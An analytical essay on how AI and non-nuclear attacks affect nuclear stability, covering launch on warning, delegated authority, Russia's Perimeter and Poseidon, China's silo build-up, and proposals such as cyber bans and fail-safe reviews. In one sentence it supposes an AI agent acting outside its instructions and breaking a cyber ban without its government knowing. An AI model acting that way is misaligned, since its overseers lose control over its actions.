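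A government's declarations are evidence of what it considers important. Russian and American officials have both listed attacks on nuclear command among possible reasons for using nuclear weapons. So a commander who plans to damage a rival's command network to win a conventional battle can't assume that the rival will see the attack as minor.

### Protecting an arsenal that may not survive

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that a technological breakthrough that left the country's nuclear forces or command highly vulnerable would "dramatically affect" its policy and posture. It didn't say how, but governments that doubted their forces would survive have built more weapons, prepared to fire sooner, delegated authority to launch, and automated parts of retaliation.

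A larger arsenal leaves more weapons intact after an attack, and China's is growing fast. Kadlec told Congress that it had grown from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and was on track for more than 1,000 by 2030. According to Liang, China has also built about 350 new silos, and about 100 of the silos in its new missile fields hold missiles. An attacker would need 700 warheads to aim two at each new silo, almost half of what the New START treaty allowed the United States to deploy. Even empty silos would draw warheads if the attacker couldn't tell which ones were empty. But a rival may build more weapons in response, and more weapons, crews and convoys create more opportunities for accidents.

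Launch on warning protects missiles in silos. The Pentagon believes China is working towards this capability, and reports that China tested several long-range missiles in quick succession in December 2024. In its white paper, China refers only to improving early warning and "rapid response". American officials argued in 2018 that taking US silo-based missiles off alert would be more dangerous than keeping them on alert, because crews would have to rush to prepare them in a crisis and an enemy might attack first.

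The danger of launch on warning is that a government may mistake a false alarm or a conventional attack for a nuclear attack. If each country with this posture had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of firing by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 50 years would be about 10% with two such countries and about 14% with three. The true risk is unknown and would rise sharply in a crisis.

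AI might reduce the number of false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or recognise when a sensor is faulty. But identifying a missile doesn't reveal why someone fired it. Agahi cites the American strike in February 2026 that killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran, as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Officers considering launch on warning would have much less time for such checks.

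Delegated authority lets commanders retaliate if an attack kills their country's leaders or cuts the leaders' communications. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders this authority in the late 1950s. British missile submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. If 20 commanders could each launch alone, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of doing so without good reason, the risk of at least one such launch over a decade would be about 2%.

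The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a partly automated system for ordering retaliation. According to most accounts, as summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, if the system detected a nuclear attack, it notified the General Staff and waited for a response. If none came, it transferred launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order to attack the United States. Historians disagree about these details and about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

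A leader who trusted such a system would have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because retaliation would still follow if the attack were real. Cutting communications alone shouldn't trigger the system, because it first checks for a nuclear attack. But if its sensors also falsely detected a nuclear explosion, losing contact with headquarters would make the error much harder to correct. A conventional or cyber attack on headquarters would therefore remove a safeguard, even if the attacker did not mean to threaten nuclear forces.

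Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered uncrewed torpedo that could carry a nuclear warhead under missile defences. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had recently tested it. In theory, Poseidon could wait near an enemy's coast for years, which would protect it from an attack on Russia's bases. But it would be hard to supervise with nobody aboard, and a navy that found one offshore might take it for the start of an attack.

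### Whether governments are changing their postures because of AI

None of these accounts attributes an actual change in nuclear posture to AI. In its white paper, China blames American nuclear forces and accuses the United States of "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense on purpose". American intelligence agencies wrote in March 2026 that Chinese officials probably feared that the Golden Dome missile defence would make the United States more willing to use force in a crisis. Kadlec justified American nuclear modernisation mainly by the need to deter China and Russia at the same time.

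The timing also suggests that recent AI didn't start China's build-up, since independent analysts had found the new silos in satellite images by 2021. AI may still be a reason to continue it. Governments don't like to admit that their forces are vulnerable, and China's complaints about missile defence could include a fear of what AI will add to it. Correll did say that the drone attack on Russia's bombers showed an urgent need for better protection. He was responding to a non-nuclear threat, though not to AI in particular.

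In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their analysis from two years earlier. They found in June that using AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continued in areas such as protecting nuclear command from hackers. The Pentagon was more interested in AI for intelligence analysis, planning and conventional operations. This eases the concern that machines will take part in launch decisions, but AI could do most to threaten another country's nuclear forces through intelligence and conventional operations.

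American strategy on damage limitation may soon change. Damage limitation means destroying or disabling an enemy's nuclear weapons before they hit their targets, by bombing, interception or non-physical means such as hacking. AI could help with all of these. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) cites an NBC News report that the leaders of the Pentagon's review want to give damage limitation less emphasis. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) supports dropping the damage limitation requirement altogether, arguing that it gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis.

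The plan might not reassure Russia and China. Whatever the new guidance says, their planners would still see American satellites, interceptors and long-range missiles that could serve the old strategy. The Pentagon also wants more options for using tactical nuclear weapons in regional wars, which could make a limited nuclear war more likely. Supporters of a larger arsenal object that threats of limited use are credible only if the United States can also win at the next level of escalation.

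### Promises and proposals

| Measure | Does it cover non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces? | Could another country check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | No | Hardly at all |
| Ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command | Yes | Partly, by finding intruders |
| Duty to report interference with warning systems (1971) | Yes, but doesn't ban them | Partly |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Some accidents and encounters | Partly, by watching behaviour |
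| Fail-safe reviews | If the reviewers include them | No, unless the owner shares the results |

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar pledge in a paper for a 2022 meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scharre and Depp call the Chinese statement "a valuable first step". A country could keep this promise and still use AI to hunt submarines or break into a rival's command network.

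Nobody has a practical way to verify the promise. Launch software is among a country's most secret technology, and an update could turn a program that advises officers into one that acts without them. Daryl Kimball complains in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that governments haven't even agreed on definitions. Since 2022, American policy has required a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but an officer who approves whatever an AI program reports might satisfy that wording.

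Kimball warns that autonomous weapons outside nuclear command could strike nuclear infrastructure and provoke retaliation, and says that India launched such an attack in 2025. Public evidence doesn't show that the weapons were autonomous or that India meant to hit nuclear sites. He proposes automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. Countries could extend this idea to conventional weapons by programming them to avoid a rival's nuclear forces. But the software would need data identifying what to avoid, and no country will tell a rival where its mobile launchers are hidden.

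Acton and other researchers have proposed that nuclear powers promise not to carry out cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems. This would address one of the most dangerous non-nuclear threats. However, a government could check compliance only by searching its own networks. If it had a 20% chance each year of finding a hidden intruder, the intruder would have about a one-in-three chance of going unnoticed for five years.

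Governments would also have to decide whether the ban covered spying, which they may be unwilling to give up, and whether it covered networks that nuclear and conventional forces share. Excluding those networks would leave them open to attack, while including them would protect much of an opponent's conventional command. An AI agent acting outside its instructions could also break the ban without its government's knowledge.

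In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications if this could create a risk of nuclear war. By talking, they might learn that the cause was a fault or a third party. But a government that suspects its rival may not want to reveal what it has noticed, and China isn't a party to the agreement.

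India and Pakistan made a more direct promise in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They exchange lists of these installations every January. An attack would be easy to detect, but the agreement was written mainly for reactors and fuel plants and doesn't clearly protect missile bases or command posts.

Horowitz has proposed an autonomous incidents agreement to deal with accidents involving military AI. It is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft operating near each other and established regular meetings between the two navies. Under Horowitz's agreement, governments would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. If an American underwater drone collided with a Chinese missile submarine, for example, officials would have an established channel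 for explaining what had happened.

Such an agreement wouldn't stop a navy from following the submarine on purpose. China could observe how the drone behaved, but not whether a person or the drone's software had chosen the course. The United States could describe a deliberate approach as a malfunction. Sixty countries have endorsed a broader declaration on responsible military use of AI, which promotes shared norms but doesn't provide for inspections.

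A government can conduct a fail-safe review without agreement from other states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes these reviews as regular, independent checks for anything that could cause accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. It argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the assumptions that systems will behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It also recommends that governments examine the AI that supports intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, as well as the launch decision. For instance, a reviewer could ask what officers would see if a conventional war disabled a shared satellite while a hacker altered the remaining data.

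A country benefits from fixing the faults it finds whether or not its rivals do the same. It won't want to publish the faults, so outsiders can't judge how good the review was. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, likewise recommends considering AI in reviews of the American arsenal. It adds that using AI to better defend cyber and space systems would give rivals less reason to attack them. Such defences address non-nuclear threats more directly than a promise of human control does, although a rival might be unable to tell a defensive cyber programme from an offensive one.

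### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits the size of any country's nuclear arsenal. The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means that the other used to check compliance. That ban expired while satellites were becoming more attractive targets.

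The prospects for a replacement are poor. According to the Arms Control Association, President Trump has talked about negotiating with Russia and China but has taken no meaningful steps towards sustained talks. China says the United States and Russia should reduce their much larger arsenals first. In December 2025, the United States dropped a legal statement that it would rely on nuclear deterrence, rather than missile defence, against large attacks by countries such as Russia and China. The statement was meant to assure both countries that American defences wouldn't threaten their ability to retaliate.

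China proposes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (itself, the United States, Russia, Britain and France) promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. If they believed the promise, each would have less reason to fear a nuclear strike after losing a satellite or a radar. But each might feel safer attacking the others' nuclear forces with conventional weapons, since the promise would forbid a nuclear reply. A no-first-use agreement would be safer with a second promise not to attack nuclear forces by other means, but governments haven't agreed on how to define or verify such a promise.
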